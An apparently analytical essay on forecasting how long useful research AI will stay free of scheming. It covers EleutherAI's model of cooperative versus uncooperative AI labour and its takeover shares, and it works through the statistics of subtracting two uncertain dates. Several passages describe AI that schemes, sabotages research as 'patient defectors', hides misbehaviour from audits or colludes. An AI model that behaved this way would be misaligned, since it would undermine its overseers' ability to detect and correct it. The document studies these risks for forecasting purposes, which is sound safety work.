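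The median of 1.4 years therefore applies only to runs with a bad outcome. More than half of all runs either never reach 20% (about 43%) or reach it more than three years after parity (another 14%). Only about 6% reach it around parity or earlier.

The calendar times also depend on the simple assumption that AI labour keeps doubling every five months. The median crossing comes 3.3 doublings after parity, and those doublings would take about eight months if the doubling time fell to two and a half months. In a takeoff model, the doubling time would change during the run.

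The results depend as much on the parameter ranges as on the equations. EleutherAI says its central estimate gives neither pool an advantage, but it drew k_uu evenly from 0.85 to 1.35. Uncooperative labour therefore reproduces better than cooperative labour in 70% of draws, and in over 60% its advantage exceeds the 3–4% that leads to takeover in the central run. A range centred on 1 would have produced fewer bad outcomes, and probably slower ones. On the other hand, every run keeps its parameters constant. When EleutherAI let self-propagation and leakage vary over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the variations were. Brief periods that favour cooperative AI bring little lasting safety, so they don't offset the permanent damage that brief periods favouring uncooperative AI can do.

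Developers in this model would usually get some warning. The chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than today, and falls to 29% if it is higher. When AI labour reaches five times human labour, these chances are 79% and 22%. However, for every good run there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely, so a clean record can't establish that AI development is safe.

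### Is today's misbehaviour the right input?

The biggest problem with the calibration is that it treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, even though hardly any of it is. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language version of the model, says that almost all current uncooperative behaviour is leakage and that uncooperative models can't yet survive without human help. Much of the misbehaviour in the Gemini audits doesn't look like the start of a cycle either. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the cases to overeagerness, in which the AI pursues its goal or plays its role too enthusiastically. Misbehaviour rates tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the rates rose to as much as 8% with an auditor that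 deliberately tried to provoke failures. Rates that depend this much on the design of the test are a poor basis for a long-run forecast.

EleutherAI concedes that this is crude, but argues that misbehaviour will become better at propagating itself, so today's total can stand in for the self-propagating part later. That could be right, but the central run is then a forecast from an assumed future condition, not from the present one. If a tenth of misbehaviour becomes self-propagating, the long-run share is 1.5% and there is no crisis.

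Critics could also object that the model treats leakage as constant. More capable AI will take on broader goals, which will conflict with safety rules more often. An AI told to increase its company's market share has more reason to break rules than one told to do well on a benchmark. EleutherAI replies that its leakage estimate already comes partly from tests with conflicting incentives, that treating all misbehaviour as self-propagating already builds in a rise, and that its random draws include leakage rates as high as 95%. The draws help because leakage from people stays near 6% in every run, so when AI leakage is much higher, the average rises as AI replaces people. But the rise follows the division of labour between people and AI and levels off once AI does nearly everything, so it can't represent alignment suddenly becoming harder at, say, the level of the best human researchers.

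*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a quantity between 0 and 1 that decays in proportion to the gap between what AI can measure and what people can verify. Safety work slows the decay, but it uses the same scarce human effort as work on capabilities. If capability outruns verification, the decay keeps speeding up, which does not happen in a model with a constant leakage rate.

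Deception is harder to capture in this model. EleutherAI argues, correctly, that a deceiver can distort observed misbehaviour much more easily than it can change the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. But EleutherAI estimates the leakage rate from observed misbehaviour, so a deceiver that hides its misbehaviour well also lowers that estimate.

In the companion essay, Johnston considers "patient defectors", AIs that save their misbehaviour for rare, valuable opportunities and are the closest thing in this work to schemers. Johnston gives several reasons why they might not win if cooperative labour starts out dominant. An AI that can sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research will struggle to keep a new monitoring method from being discovered. If defectors spread through a deliberate strategy, the much larger cooperative side will probably find that strategy first. If they spread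 for other reasons, later audits will keep finding new misbehaviour in old models for longer than expected. Johnston considers these answers plausible but not airtight, and they don't apply if defectors are already numerous.

The model has received little outside criticism so far. A reader of Johnston's essay asked whether audits are becoming more sensitive without becoming less accurate, since a rising count of flagged behaviour could mean more false alarms. The objection is a good one because EleutherAI supports its model with the finding that newer audits detect more misbehaviour in the same Anthropic models, and more false alarms would produce the same pattern. EleutherAI also assumes that fixes are never applied to cooperative labour by mistake. The reader added that some cooperation is harmful, such as collusion between misaligned AIs.

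Johnston is least satisfied with leakage and self-propagation and, because the results are very sensitive to them, puts little weight on the outputs as predictions. This seems right, and the 25% and the 1.4 years are best read as examples of what the equations can produce.

### Shares and thresholds compared

A model of shares has some advantages over a threshold. Unlike a hazard table, it includes the feedback between misbehaviour and oversight, in which uncooperative AI weakens the monitoring that would have held it back. It also depends on quantities that people can partly measure. EleutherAI suggests re-auditing old models with new tools. Once new tools stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, developers know roughly how much there was and how much the original audits missed. So far, Anthropic's audit scores have not begun to level off.

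But anyone who wants a date for S still has to choose a threshold for what share counts as too much. In the central run, the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after parity and 20% more than five years after it. Choosing 20% instead of 10% therefore delays S by well over three years, and both thresholds are arbitrary.

The uncooperative share also weights all tasks equally. It could be 5% because an AI cheats on routine coding tasks, or only 0.1% because the AI sabotages the one experiment that would have exposed it. The share is quite a good measure for estimating how much useful research developers can get out of AI, but the hiding and takeover levels from Greenblatt's argument are more relevant to estimating when an AI could take over.

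Gradual models can also produce thresholds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models natural selection between aligned AI, which uses some of its resources to help people, and self-directed AI, which uses everything to replicate itself. AIs that share weights or infrastructure can fail together, and if people prefer to restore the ones that helped them, alignment can become an advantage. Selection then favours a mixture of the two behaviours. But it favours no alignment at all if people are too inaccurate in choosing which AIs to restore, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself, even when people choose perfectly. These thresholds concern how much AI depends on people and how accurately people choose, so they might not correspond to any fixed level of effective compute.

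Lo and Zhao also give a reason to doubt EleutherAI's result that fixing misbehaviour faster always reduces the uncooperative share. EleutherAI's equations produce this result because the amount of active evasion in them depends on how much uncooperative labour there is, not on how harshly developers respond. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties have to be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour, but if they are too strong and evaluation is imperfect, selection favours AI that merely appears to comply or that evades control. Alignment established through control can also erode once the restrictions end.

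The uncooperative share can also rise suddenly. EleutherAI applied its equations to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which one generation of AI is not adversarially misaligned and the next is. It modelled this change as a jump in leakage to 90%. The uncooperative share is about 25% when AI labour is ten times human labour, and close to 100% when it is a hundred times human labour. Observed misbehaviour rises noticeably before it falls, because the new uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways to hide. EleutherAI thinks leakage changes too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*.

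A forecaster could therefore combine the two approaches. A hazard table would be used to sample the capability level at which leakage jumps, and the share equations to calculate how far uncooperative labour spreads and how soon audits show it. S would be the date of the jump, which is less arbitrary than the date on which the share passes 10% or 20%. The forecaster would also have to estimate the size of the jump without any data. EleutherAI inferred its 90% from the scenario's prose, and warns that 80% or 99% would have given sharply different results.

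## What distribution follows from subtracting two uncertain dates?

A forecaster who has distributions for U and S, whether from a hazard table or another method, still has to subtract one from the other. In an invented example, U is centred on the start of 2028 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and S is centred on the middle of 2029 with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), so each date has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling within one standard deviation of its centre. For now, assume that S is certain to arrive at some point.

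### The mean and the spread

The mean of W is the difference between the two means, which is 1.5 years here. This is true regardless of how the two dates are related.

The spread does depend on how they are related. In any one run of a simulation, W misses its mean by the amount that S misses its own mean, minus the amount that U does. Squaring that difference and averaging over all runs gives

var(W) = var(S) + var(U) − 2ρ × sd(S) × sd(U)

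where var is the variance, sd is its square root (the standard deviation) and ρ is the correlation between the two dates. The variances add even though the dates subtract, because a mistake about either date is also a mistake about the interval. The last term appears because some mistakes cancel. If U and S both come two years late, W doesn't change at all.

In the example, the variance of W is 6.25 + 4 − 10ρ. If the two dates are also jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normal too, then W is normal and

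P(W < 0) = Φ(−mean(W) / sd(W))

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of W (years) | 80% range of W (years) | Chance that scheming comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 3.9 | −3.5 to 6.5 | 35% |
| 0 | 3.2 | −2.6 to 5.6 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | −1.4 to 4.4 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.4 to 3.4 | 16% |

If the two dates are uncorrelated, W is more uncertain than either date, and its standard deviation is over twice its mean. A forecaster whose best guess is 18 months of useful AI without scheming should therefore give about a one in three chance that scheming comes first. The chance that such a period lasts at least three years is about the same, because three years is as far above the mean as zero is below it.

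Correlation has the most effect when ρ is close to 1. Raising ρ from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a negative interval by only nine percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers that chance by seven, from 16% to 9%. When ρ is 1, the chance is about 0.1%. W still varies then, with a standard deviation of half a year, because S has a wider spread than U.

The row for 0.8 has a simple interpretation. Suppose the forecaster first draws U, then separately draws an interval with a mean of 1.5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and adds the two to get S. The variance of S is then 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, exactly as in the example, and the correlation between U and S comes out at 0.8. So anyone who thinks that scheming follows useful AI by some uncertain lag, and that the lag has nothing to do with the calendar, has already chosen ρ = 0.8 for these two spreads. Someone who thinks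 the two dates have nothing to do with each other has chosen zero. (Which of these is more reasonable is a question about the causes of scheming, not about arithmetic.)

### How little the two date forecasts settle alone

Suppose a forecaster has the two distributions but no idea how the dates are related. What can they still conclude about W?

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov posed the equivalent problem for a sum of two uncertain quantities. According to Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. The results, usually called the Makarov bounds, also work for a difference. Write F_S(t) for the probability that S has arrived by time t, and F_U(t) for the same probability for U. For continuous distributions like those in the example, the probability that W is at most w years is no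 lower than

the largest value, over all t, of F_S(t) − F_U(t − w)

or zero if that is negative, and no higher than

1 + the smallest value, over all t, of F_S(t) − F_U(t − w)

or 1 if that is higher.

The upper bound is easier to understand with w set to zero. By early May 2029, U has arrived with a probability of 75% and S with a probability of 47%. Even if U has arrived in every case where S has, the probability that useful AI has arrived and scheming hasn't is at least 27%. W is positive in those cases, so the chance that scheming comes first can't exceed 73%. The same argument works for any date, but early May 2029 gives the tightest limit.

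For the lower bound, the forecaster needs a date by which S is more likely than U to have arrived. Because S has the wider spread, such dates exist only in the extreme early tail. The largest gap is in 2021, when the probabilities are 0.05% for S and 0.04% for U, so the lower bound is about 0.01%, which is effectively zero. The two date forecasts alone therefore allow the chance of a negative interval to be anywhere from about 0 to 73%. By symmetry, the chance of at least three usable years has the same range.

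The bound is 73%, although jointly normal dates never give more than 37%, even with a correlation of −1. Fan and Park (2010) point out in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* that perfect correlation, positive or negative, does not produce the extreme cases. Reaching 73% requires matching the earliest 73% of scheming dates, in order, with the latest 73% of usefulness dates, so that scheming comes first in every one of those pairs, sometimes only just. The remaining 27% pairs very early usefulness with very late scheming, so W is more than four years.

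This forecast is contrived, because it requires that useful AI either arrives by late 2026 and stays safe into the 2030s, or arrives after scheming, with nothing in between. But its correlation is only slightly negative, between −0.1 and −0.2. Jointly normal dates with the same correlation give a 33% chance of a negative interval. So ρ alone doesn't determine the answer, and the forecaster also has to specify the kind of joint distribution. The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption of joint normality.

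Zhang and Richardson's paper also corrects the formula for distributions with lumps of probability on particular values, which matters here because many people forecast in whole years. In one of their examples, the older formula gives a lower bound of zero, but the correct bound is 20%. With lumps, the bounds also depend on whether ties count. Suppose again that U is equally likely to be 2027, 2028 or 2034, and S is equally likely to be 2028, 2030 or 2035. The chance that scheming comes strictly first can't exceed one third, but counting ties raises that maximum to two thirds. A forecaster who rounds to years should probably treat a tie as unresolved and go back to months.

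A forecaster can narrow the 0 to 73% range in a few ways. Fan and Park show that bounds generally tighten when they use observed characteristics related to both quantities. Similarly, a forecaster can give U and S separately for each of several scenarios, work out the bounds within each scenario, and average them. Suppose a shared factor such as the growth of computing power moves both dates by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1.7 years, and that within a scenario that fixes this factor, the standard deviation is 1 year for U and 1.8 years for S. The bounds then narrow to about 1% and 55%. This range is still wide, but it rules out a probability well above 50% that scheming comes first, without assuming anything about how the leftover uncertainties are related.

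A forecaster can also assume how U and S are related. Economists make this kind of assumption when they study a policy's effect on individuals, because they can observe each person with the policy or without it, but not both. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) first bounds the proportion of borrowers whose costs would rise if lenders had to use structured repayments. It then assumes that each borrower would have the same rank among borrowers under either system, which gives a single estimate that about 90% of borrowers would benefit. Applied to U and S, the same assumption means that whenever U is early for its distribution, S is equally early for its own. In the running example, this is the case where ρ is 1 and scheming almost never comes first. Because a precise answer obtained this way depends on the assumption, a forecaster should also report how much the answer changes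 without it.

Finally, a forecaster could estimate the interval directly. Lifland did this for the AI Futures Project's own milestones in its December 2025 forecasts. He raised the model's chance that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder within a year from 26% to 30%, without starting from separate dates for the two. Halstead used a similar method in August. He reweighted the simulation runs to match his own dates for the Automated Coder, which changed the overall distribution of dates but not the takeoff length in each run. A forecaster with a scheming threshold in the model could do the same, which would change the distribution of U without making U independent of S.

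### Skewed dates

Normal distributions are a bad fit for dates close to the present. In the example, U has a 31% chance of falling before 2027, and S has a 16% chance. If neither date has passed by then, the forecaster has to remove those parts of the distributions and rescale the rest. If the dates are independent, this moves the mean of U later by a year and the mean of S later by 0.7 years, so the mean interval shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2 years. The chance of a negative interval happens to stay at 32%.

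Removing past dates also leaves each distribution with a longer tail on the late side. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that the mean interval still equals the difference between the mean dates, but the median interval generally doesn't equal the difference between the median dates.

To see the size of the effect, keep the medians at 2028.0 and 2029.5, but let both waiting times from the start of 2027 be lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normal. With a standard deviation of 1 for each logarithm, U has an 80% range of about 2027.3 to 2030.6, and S one of about 2027.7 to 2036.0. If the dates are independent, then:

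- the difference between the medians is 1.5 years
- the median interval is 1.3 years
- the mean interval is 2.5 years
- scheming comes first 26% of the time.

The mean is high because scheming arrives very late in a minority of runs. In most runs, developers get much less than 2.5 years. "About a year and a half" is therefore a poor summary of the distribution.

Fan and Park give two conditions under which percentiles can be subtracted. U and S must be perfectly positively dependent, meaning they always fall at the same percentile of their own distributions, and the gap between matching percentiles must grow from the early end to the late end. The lognormal example would satisfy both conditions if the dates moved together perfectly, since S would then always be 2.5 times as far away as U. The median interval would indeed be 1.5 years in that case, but few forecasters would claim that the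 dates are so tightly linked.

The mean is hardly worth reporting when a distribution has a very long tail. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder, the 10% of probability beyond 2085 alone pulls the mean at least five years later. If a forecaster used such a distribution for U, the mean interval would depend heavily on guesses about the end of the century. Percentiles of W, taken from the simulation runs, depend much less on those guesses.

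### When scheming may never come

So far S has always arrived. Most of the estimates for scheming leave a good chance that it doesn't, and medical statisticians have a ready-made way of handling this. When they study relapse in a disease that some patients recover from permanently, they split the patients into those who will relapse eventually and those who are cured. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) sets out the standard version, which in the notation for scheming is

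P(S > t) = (1 − q) + q × P(S > t, given that scheming comes)

As before, q is the probability that AI ever crosses the threshold. As t grows, the second term shrinks to zero and the probability levels off at 1 − q. *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) gives cured patients an event time of infinity. Statisticians call a distribution like this "improper", but *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) argues that the distinction is only terminological. It is an ordinary distribution with a lump of probability at infinity.

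Suppose the example also includes a 30% chance that scheming never arrives, and that this chance is independent of when useful AI arrives. The earlier figures then apply only if scheming does arrive.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming comes first, given that it comes | 32% | 16% |
| Scheming comes first, overall | 22% | 11% |
| Useful AI comes first and scheming follows | 48% | 59% |
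| Scheming never comes | 30% | 30% |
| Median interval, given that scheming comes | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Median interval, overall | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |

Both kinds of figure are useful, but for different decisions. A developer deciding how much to rely on research AI needs the overall chance of 22%. Someone preparing for scheming needs to know how much time there will be if scheming does come. The overall median of 3.3 years would mislead them, because much of it reflects cases with nothing to prepare for.

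The interval has no finite mean across all runs, because it is infinite in 30% of them. Forecasters sometimes get around this by capping the interval at a fixed number of years, but then the cap largely determines the average. If ρ is zero and each run counts at most ten years of usable time, the average is 4.5 years, of which 3 come from the runs where scheming never arrives. Raising the cap to twenty years increases the average to 7.5 years, even though the assumptions about AI are the same.

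It is also hard to learn from experience what q is. *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* explains the problem with patients: someone who leaves a study before relapsing looks the same as someone who is cured, so the study has to continue until the slowest relapses would have shown up. The same goes for AI that hasn't schemed yet. In the example, a clean record up to 2030 would raise the probability of "never" from 30% to about 50%, and a clean record up to mid 2034 would raise it to 95%. These figures rely entirely on the assumed timing. A forecaster who thought scheming might take until 2050 to appear would learn much less from the same record. (And a clean record is itself uncertain if the AI is good at hiding.)

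### Why negative intervals have to stay in

A negative time interval can be valid, since the event expected second sometimes happens first. Epidemiologists saw this early in the COVID-19 pandemic when they measured the serial interval, which is the time from when one person shows symptoms to when the person they infect does. Sometimes the second person fell ill first. *Serial Interval of COVID-19 among Publicly Reported Confirmed Cases* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) examined 468 cases in China and found a mean interval of 3.96 days with a standard deviation of 4.75 days. In 12.6% of the case reports, the timing indicated that the first person had passed on the virus before showing symptoms.

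Those cases were among the most important in the data because they suggested that isolating people once they felt ill would come too late to stop much of the spread. *Estimation of the serial interval and proportion of pre-symptomatic transmission events*, which used contact tracing data from Ireland, kept negative intervals for a similar reason, but removed any below −10 days or above 28 days. *Estimating transmission dynamics and serial interval of the first wave of COVID-19*, a study from Tunisia, fitted its distributions both with and without the non-positive values. It saw no reason to exclude those values and warned against making projections from the data without them.

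In the scheming example, the mean interval is 1.5 years if the dates are independent. If the forecaster trims every run in which scheming comes first, the mean of the remaining runs is 3.2 years. Trimming more than doubles the expected interval and sets the forecast probability of the worst outcome to zero.

The choice of distribution can introduce the same mistake. Lognormal, Weibull and gamma distributions are often used for waiting times, and none of them allows values below zero. They are fine for U or S, counted from today, but using one for W means assuming that scheming never comes first. The Tunisian study avoided this problem by adding 12 days to every interval before fitting, which works if no true interval is below −12 days. A forecaster could also shift W, but subtracting the dates within each run is simpler.

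Some intervals can't be negative. Halstead's six-month minimum takeoff length, in the AI Futures Project's August update, doesn't wrongly exclude negative values, because AI that matches top experts at virtually everything can also code and so can't come before an Automated Coder. S is not a later stage of the same progression as U, so it need not come after U. A six-month minimum for W would therefore settle in advance what the forecaster set out to estimate.

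A normal distribution can fit the intervals poorly even when the negative values are kept. With the mean and standard deviation from Du and colleagues' data, it puts 20% of intervals below zero, well above the 12.6% of reports that indicated early transmission. The mean and standard deviation are therefore only a rough guide to the chance of a negative interval, even with hundreds of observed cases, so it's better to count the runs with negative intervals.

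### Expected usable time

There is one calculation in which negative values properly become zero. Suppose a developer wants to know how much time it will have, on average, with useful AI that isn't scheming. If scheming comes first by nine months or by five years, the answer is the same, namely none. (This is slightly too strict, since a developer might go back to an older AI or get some useful work from a schemer.) The expected usable time is the average of W over all runs after setting negative values to zero. For a normal W with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

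m × Φ(m / s) + s × φ(m / s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

Traders use the same formula to price spread options, which pay the difference between two asset prices if it is positive and nothing otherwise. *A Black-Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model* (2021) explains that this pricing is trivial if the two prices are correlated and normal, because their difference is then normal too. Usable time has the same form as the option's payout, with S and U in place of the prices.

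| Correlation ρ | Chance of no usable time | Expected usable time | Part of it in the first year after U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 35% | 2.4 years | 7.2 months |
| 0 | 32% | 2.2 years | 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 26% | 1.9 years | 8.0 months |
| 0.8 | 16% | 1.6 years | 8.9 months |

All four averages exceed the mean interval of 1.5 years. With independent dates, that mean is 2.2 years of usable time minus an average of 0.7 years by which scheming comes too early. Setting negative intervals to zero removes the 0.7 years and leaves an average of 2.2. The forecaster has to do this in each run before averaging, because the mean of 1.5 years is already positive and a limit of zero would not change it.

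Greater uncertainty raises expected usable time, because long intervals get longer and count in full, while negative ones count as zero however negative they become. If the standard deviations of both dates double and the dates remain independent, expected usable time rises from 2.2 to 3.4 years. But the chance of no usable time also rises, from 32% to 41%. (If the mean interval were negative, more uncertainty would lower that chance towards 50%.) A forecaster who centres both dates on the same year, with the original standard deviations and no correlation, should still expect nearly 1.3 years of usable time, with a 50% chance of none.

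This makes the average a risky basis for planning. A developer who looked only at the average would prefer independent dates to dates with a correlation of 0.8, although independence doubles the chance of getting no usable time. That preference makes sense if the tenth year of safe research AI is worth as much as the first. If the first year matters most, say because developers use it to build the tools for checking later AI, correlated dates are better. Counting only usable time within a year of U, the developer expects 7.5 months with independent dates and 8.9 months with a correlation of 0.8.

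The separate date forecasts constrain expected usable time fairly tightly, unlike the chance of a negative interval. Fan and Park's results imply that the average of any quantity that is convex in W (its slope never falls as W increases) is lowest when the dates have perfect positive dependence and highest when they have perfect negative dependence. Usable time is convex because its slope is zero below W = 0 and one above it. In the example, its average must therefore lie between 1.5 and 2.6 years, however the dates are related and whether or not they are jointly normal. Under the same two forecasts, the chance of no usable time could be anywhere from about 0 to 73%. The result doesn't guarantee similar bounds for the first-year figure, because that figure's slope falls back to zero once W passes one year.

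## How strongly are the two dates correlated, and why does it matter?

Much of the doubt about when AI will reach any given milestone is doubt about the pace of AI in general. Nobody knows how fast companies will add chips, how fast algorithms will improve, or how long investors will keep paying for it all. If progress is slower than expected, useful research AI comes late, and so, very probably, does AI that schemes. A simple model splits each date into a shared part and a part of its own:

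U = m_U + C + e_U

S = m_S + C + e_S

Here m_U and m_S are the forecaster's central dates, C is a shock to the general pace of AI (measured in years of delay), and e_U and e_S are errors that affect only one date. Subtracting gives

W = (m_S − m_U) + e_S − e_U

The shared shock C cancels out of W, so a forecaster can be very unsure whether useful AI is three or thirty years away and still have a fairly narrow distribution for W.

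Suppose C has a standard deviation of 2 years, e_S has one of 1.5 years, U has no error of its own, and the central dates are 1.5 years apart. If C and e_S are independent and normal, this is the earlier case in which scheming follows useful AI by an independent lag, with a correlation of 0.8 and a 16% chance that scheming comes first. Now vary only the size of the shared shock:

| Standard deviation of C (years) | Standard deviation of U | Standard deviation of S | Correlation ρ | Chance that scheming comes first | The same chance if the forecaster wrongly assumes independence |
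| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 16% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 16% | 32% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 16% | 40% |

General uncertainty about timelines doesn't make the forecast of W worse if the forecaster recognises that it affects both dates. Treating it as separate uncertainty about each date pushes the answer towards 50%.

The correlation ranges from 0.55 to 0.94 in this table, while the distribution of W stays the same. So it would be better to ask experts how long after useful AI they expect scheming to start, and how sure they are of that, than to ask how correlated the two dates are.

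We can't tell from the two date forecasts how much of the error is shared. If C has a standard deviation of 1.7 years, and the separate errors in U and S have standard deviations of 1 and 1.8 years, the overall spreads of U and S are almost the same as in the middle row. But the correlation is 0.59, and scheming comes first 23% of the time.

### Taking the dates from separate forecasts

A forecaster might take U from the AI Futures Project's simulations and S from a survey of safety researchers, then subtract random draws of U from independent random draws of S. This sets ρ to zero. One pair of draws could have useful AI arriving in 2040 because chip production stalled, and scheming arriving in 2029 because chip production boomed. The resulting W of −11 years combines two incompatible histories.

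The easiest remedy is to take only the capability level for scheming from the second source, then find the date when the same simulation run that produced U reaches that level. If the second source gives only dates, the forecaster can sort both sets of draws into scenarios for the pace of AI progress (such as slow, medium and fast) and subtract dates only within a scenario.

Updating a forecast can lead to the same mistake. In November, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. If a forecaster who had S in 2031 copied the new U but left S unchanged, the interval would grow from one year to four, even though faster research at Anthropic is no reason to think that AI will stay honest for longer.

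People who worry about AI takeover seem to have moved both dates earlier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the most extreme fears of rogue superintelligence used to be about a time perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years. This is evidence about how forecasters think, but only indirect evidence about whether the two dates move together.

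Takeoff modellers already build correlations into their simulations. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated how long AI would take to cross a series of gaps between mastering a benchmark of AI research tasks and becoming a superhuman coder. They gave the sizes of the gaps a positive correlation because the difficulties of the various capabilities are probably linked. This widened their forecast, which added the gaps together. A positive correlation narrows the forecast of W, because W is the difference between two dates. For example, if two independent quantities each have a standard deviation of six months, their sum and their difference both have a standard deviation of 8.5 months. If the quantities are perfectly correlated, the sum has a standard deviation of 12 months and the difference has a standard deviation of zero. Ignoring a positive correlation therefore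 makes a forecaster overconfident about a sum of gaps and underconfident about W.

### What moves the dates together, and what moves them apart

| Cause | Effect on U | Effect on S | Effect on W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster growth in compute | Earlier | Earlier | Closer to zero |
| Faster general algorithmic progress | Earlier | Earlier | Closer to zero |
| A pause before either date | Later | Later | Little |
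| AI that reasons in a form people can't read | Little, or earlier | Earlier | Probably lower |
| Training that helps with research tasks only | Earlier | Little | Higher |
| Sabotage by AI that already schemes | Later | None | More negative |
| Safety research by AI that is already useful | None | Later, or never | More positive |

The case for a strong positive correlation is best if S marks the date on which AI becomes able to scheme. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues) found that scores on popular benchmarks rise closely with model scale, which suggests that most benchmarks measure much the same general ability. A scheming AI needs to plan, to understand how its developers train it and to keep track of what they know. If those skills depend on the same general ability as research skills, U and S can't be very far apart. The finding concerns test scores, however, and gives little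 reason to expect an AI's inclination to scheme to depend on that ability too. If S instead marks the date on which AI becomes inclined to scheme, more of the error in S is independent of the error in U.

Whether a shock is shared can also depend on how the forecaster defines the scheming threshold. In METR's example, changing a single parameter moves the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. If the forecaster has fixed the scheming threshold in effective compute, the change delays U by two decades but delays S only as far as weaker automation slows the growth of effective compute, so W could fall by many years. If the forecaster has instead defined scheming relative to research ability, such as "one generation after the Automated Coder", the change delays both dates and W hardly changes. A forecaster using the first definition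 should check that they believe scheming depends on effective compute, since it's easy to choose that measure merely because the takeoff model already includes it.

Another shared cause affects S more than U. Safety research takes calendar time, so if AI gets good at research early, people will have had less time to prepare, and the first useful AI is more likely to scheme. Lifland and colleagues make roughly this connection when they warn that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, which they expect in 2027. Suppose the lag from U to S still has a mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, but now has a correlation of 0.3 with U. The overall chance that scheming comes first remains 16%, but it rises to 23% if U is two years earlier than expected and falls to 9% if U is two years later. A forecaster who has just moved U earlier should therefore consider shortening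 the interval as well as moving S.

The last two rows of the table are the obvious reasons to expect a lower correlation. An early schemer that spoils research delays U, so an early S goes with a late U. Useful AI that does good safety research delays scheming, so an early U goes with a late S. (The November 2025 hazard table has some of the second effect built in, because careful developers put their trustworthy AI to work on safety.)

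Neither sabotage nor safety research by useful AI can change which date comes first, because each starts only after one of the two dates has passed. Safety research lengthens only positive intervals, and sabotage lengthens only negative ones. In the case with a correlation of 0.8, suppose that safety research lengthens every positive interval by half and sabotage lengthens every negative interval by a quarter. The correlation drops to about 0.66, but the chance that scheming comes first is still 16%. A forecaster who put 0.66 into the variance formula with the original means and spreads would get about 22%.

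This argument relies on sharp thresholds. AI below the usefulness threshold can still help with safety research, and AI below the scheming threshold can still do careless or dishonest work. These effects start before U and S, so the help and the harm can begin in a different order from the two dates, though the early effects are likely to be smaller because they come from weaker AI.

### Converting a capability gap into years

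Treating a shared shock as adding the same number of years to both dates is a simplification, because if both thresholds are levels of capability, a change of pace also stretches or shrinks the time between them. Suppose AI becomes useful after 12 more OOMs of effective compute and starts to scheme after 14. At 1 OOM a year, U is 12 years away and W is two years. At 3 OOMs a year, U is four years away and W is eight months. The change of pace moves U by eight years but W by only 16 months, so most of the shock cancels, and a change of pace can't change the sign of W.

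The pace is unlikely to stay constant, however. The November 2025 forecast on LessWrong estimates that effective compute has been growing by about 3 OOMs every two years, or 1.5 a year. Once AI automates AI research, the forecaster thinks growth might reach 6 OOMs a year. Let U be the date of research automation, and let G be the scheming level minus the usefulness level, in OOMs. Then, in years,

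W = G / 6 if G is positive

W = G / 1.5 if G is negative

If scheming starts 6 orders of magnitude above the threshold for research automation, developers get one year of useful AI without scheming. If it starts 6 orders of magnitude below, it arrives four years before research automation.

To see what this does to a distribution, suppose G is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 6 OOMs. (This distribution is invented. It represents a forecaster who has no idea which threshold AI will cross first.)

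| | 1.5 OOMs a year throughout | 6 OOMs a year after research automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile of W | −5.1 years | −5.1 years |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | −1.2 years |
| 90th percentile | +5.1 years | +1.3 years |
| Chance of at least one usable year | 40% | 16% |
| Expected usable time | 1.6 years | 0.4 years |

Acceleration shortens only the positive intervals, because only they fall after research automation. The negative intervals keep their full length, so the forecaster, who began with no opinion about the order, ends up with a mean of −1.2 years. The chance that scheming comes first is still exactly 50%, so the negative mean is not a prediction that it will.

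In about 2% of these draws, the scheming level is below the level of late-2025 AI. Discarding those draws moves the 10th percentile to −4.7 years but doesn't change the general shape of the distribution.

The forecaster estimates that growth could reach 6 OOMs a year but adds that a hardware shortage could slow it again. At 3 OOMs a year after research automation, the 90th percentile would be 2.6 years and the mean −0.8 years. The speed assumed before research automation is probably out of date. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as before, some of the acceleration comes before research automation and shortens negative intervals too. Doubling the earlier speed to 3 OOMs a year and keeping 6 afterwards moves the 10th percentile to −2.6 years and the mean to −0.4 years, but doesn't change the 90th percentile.

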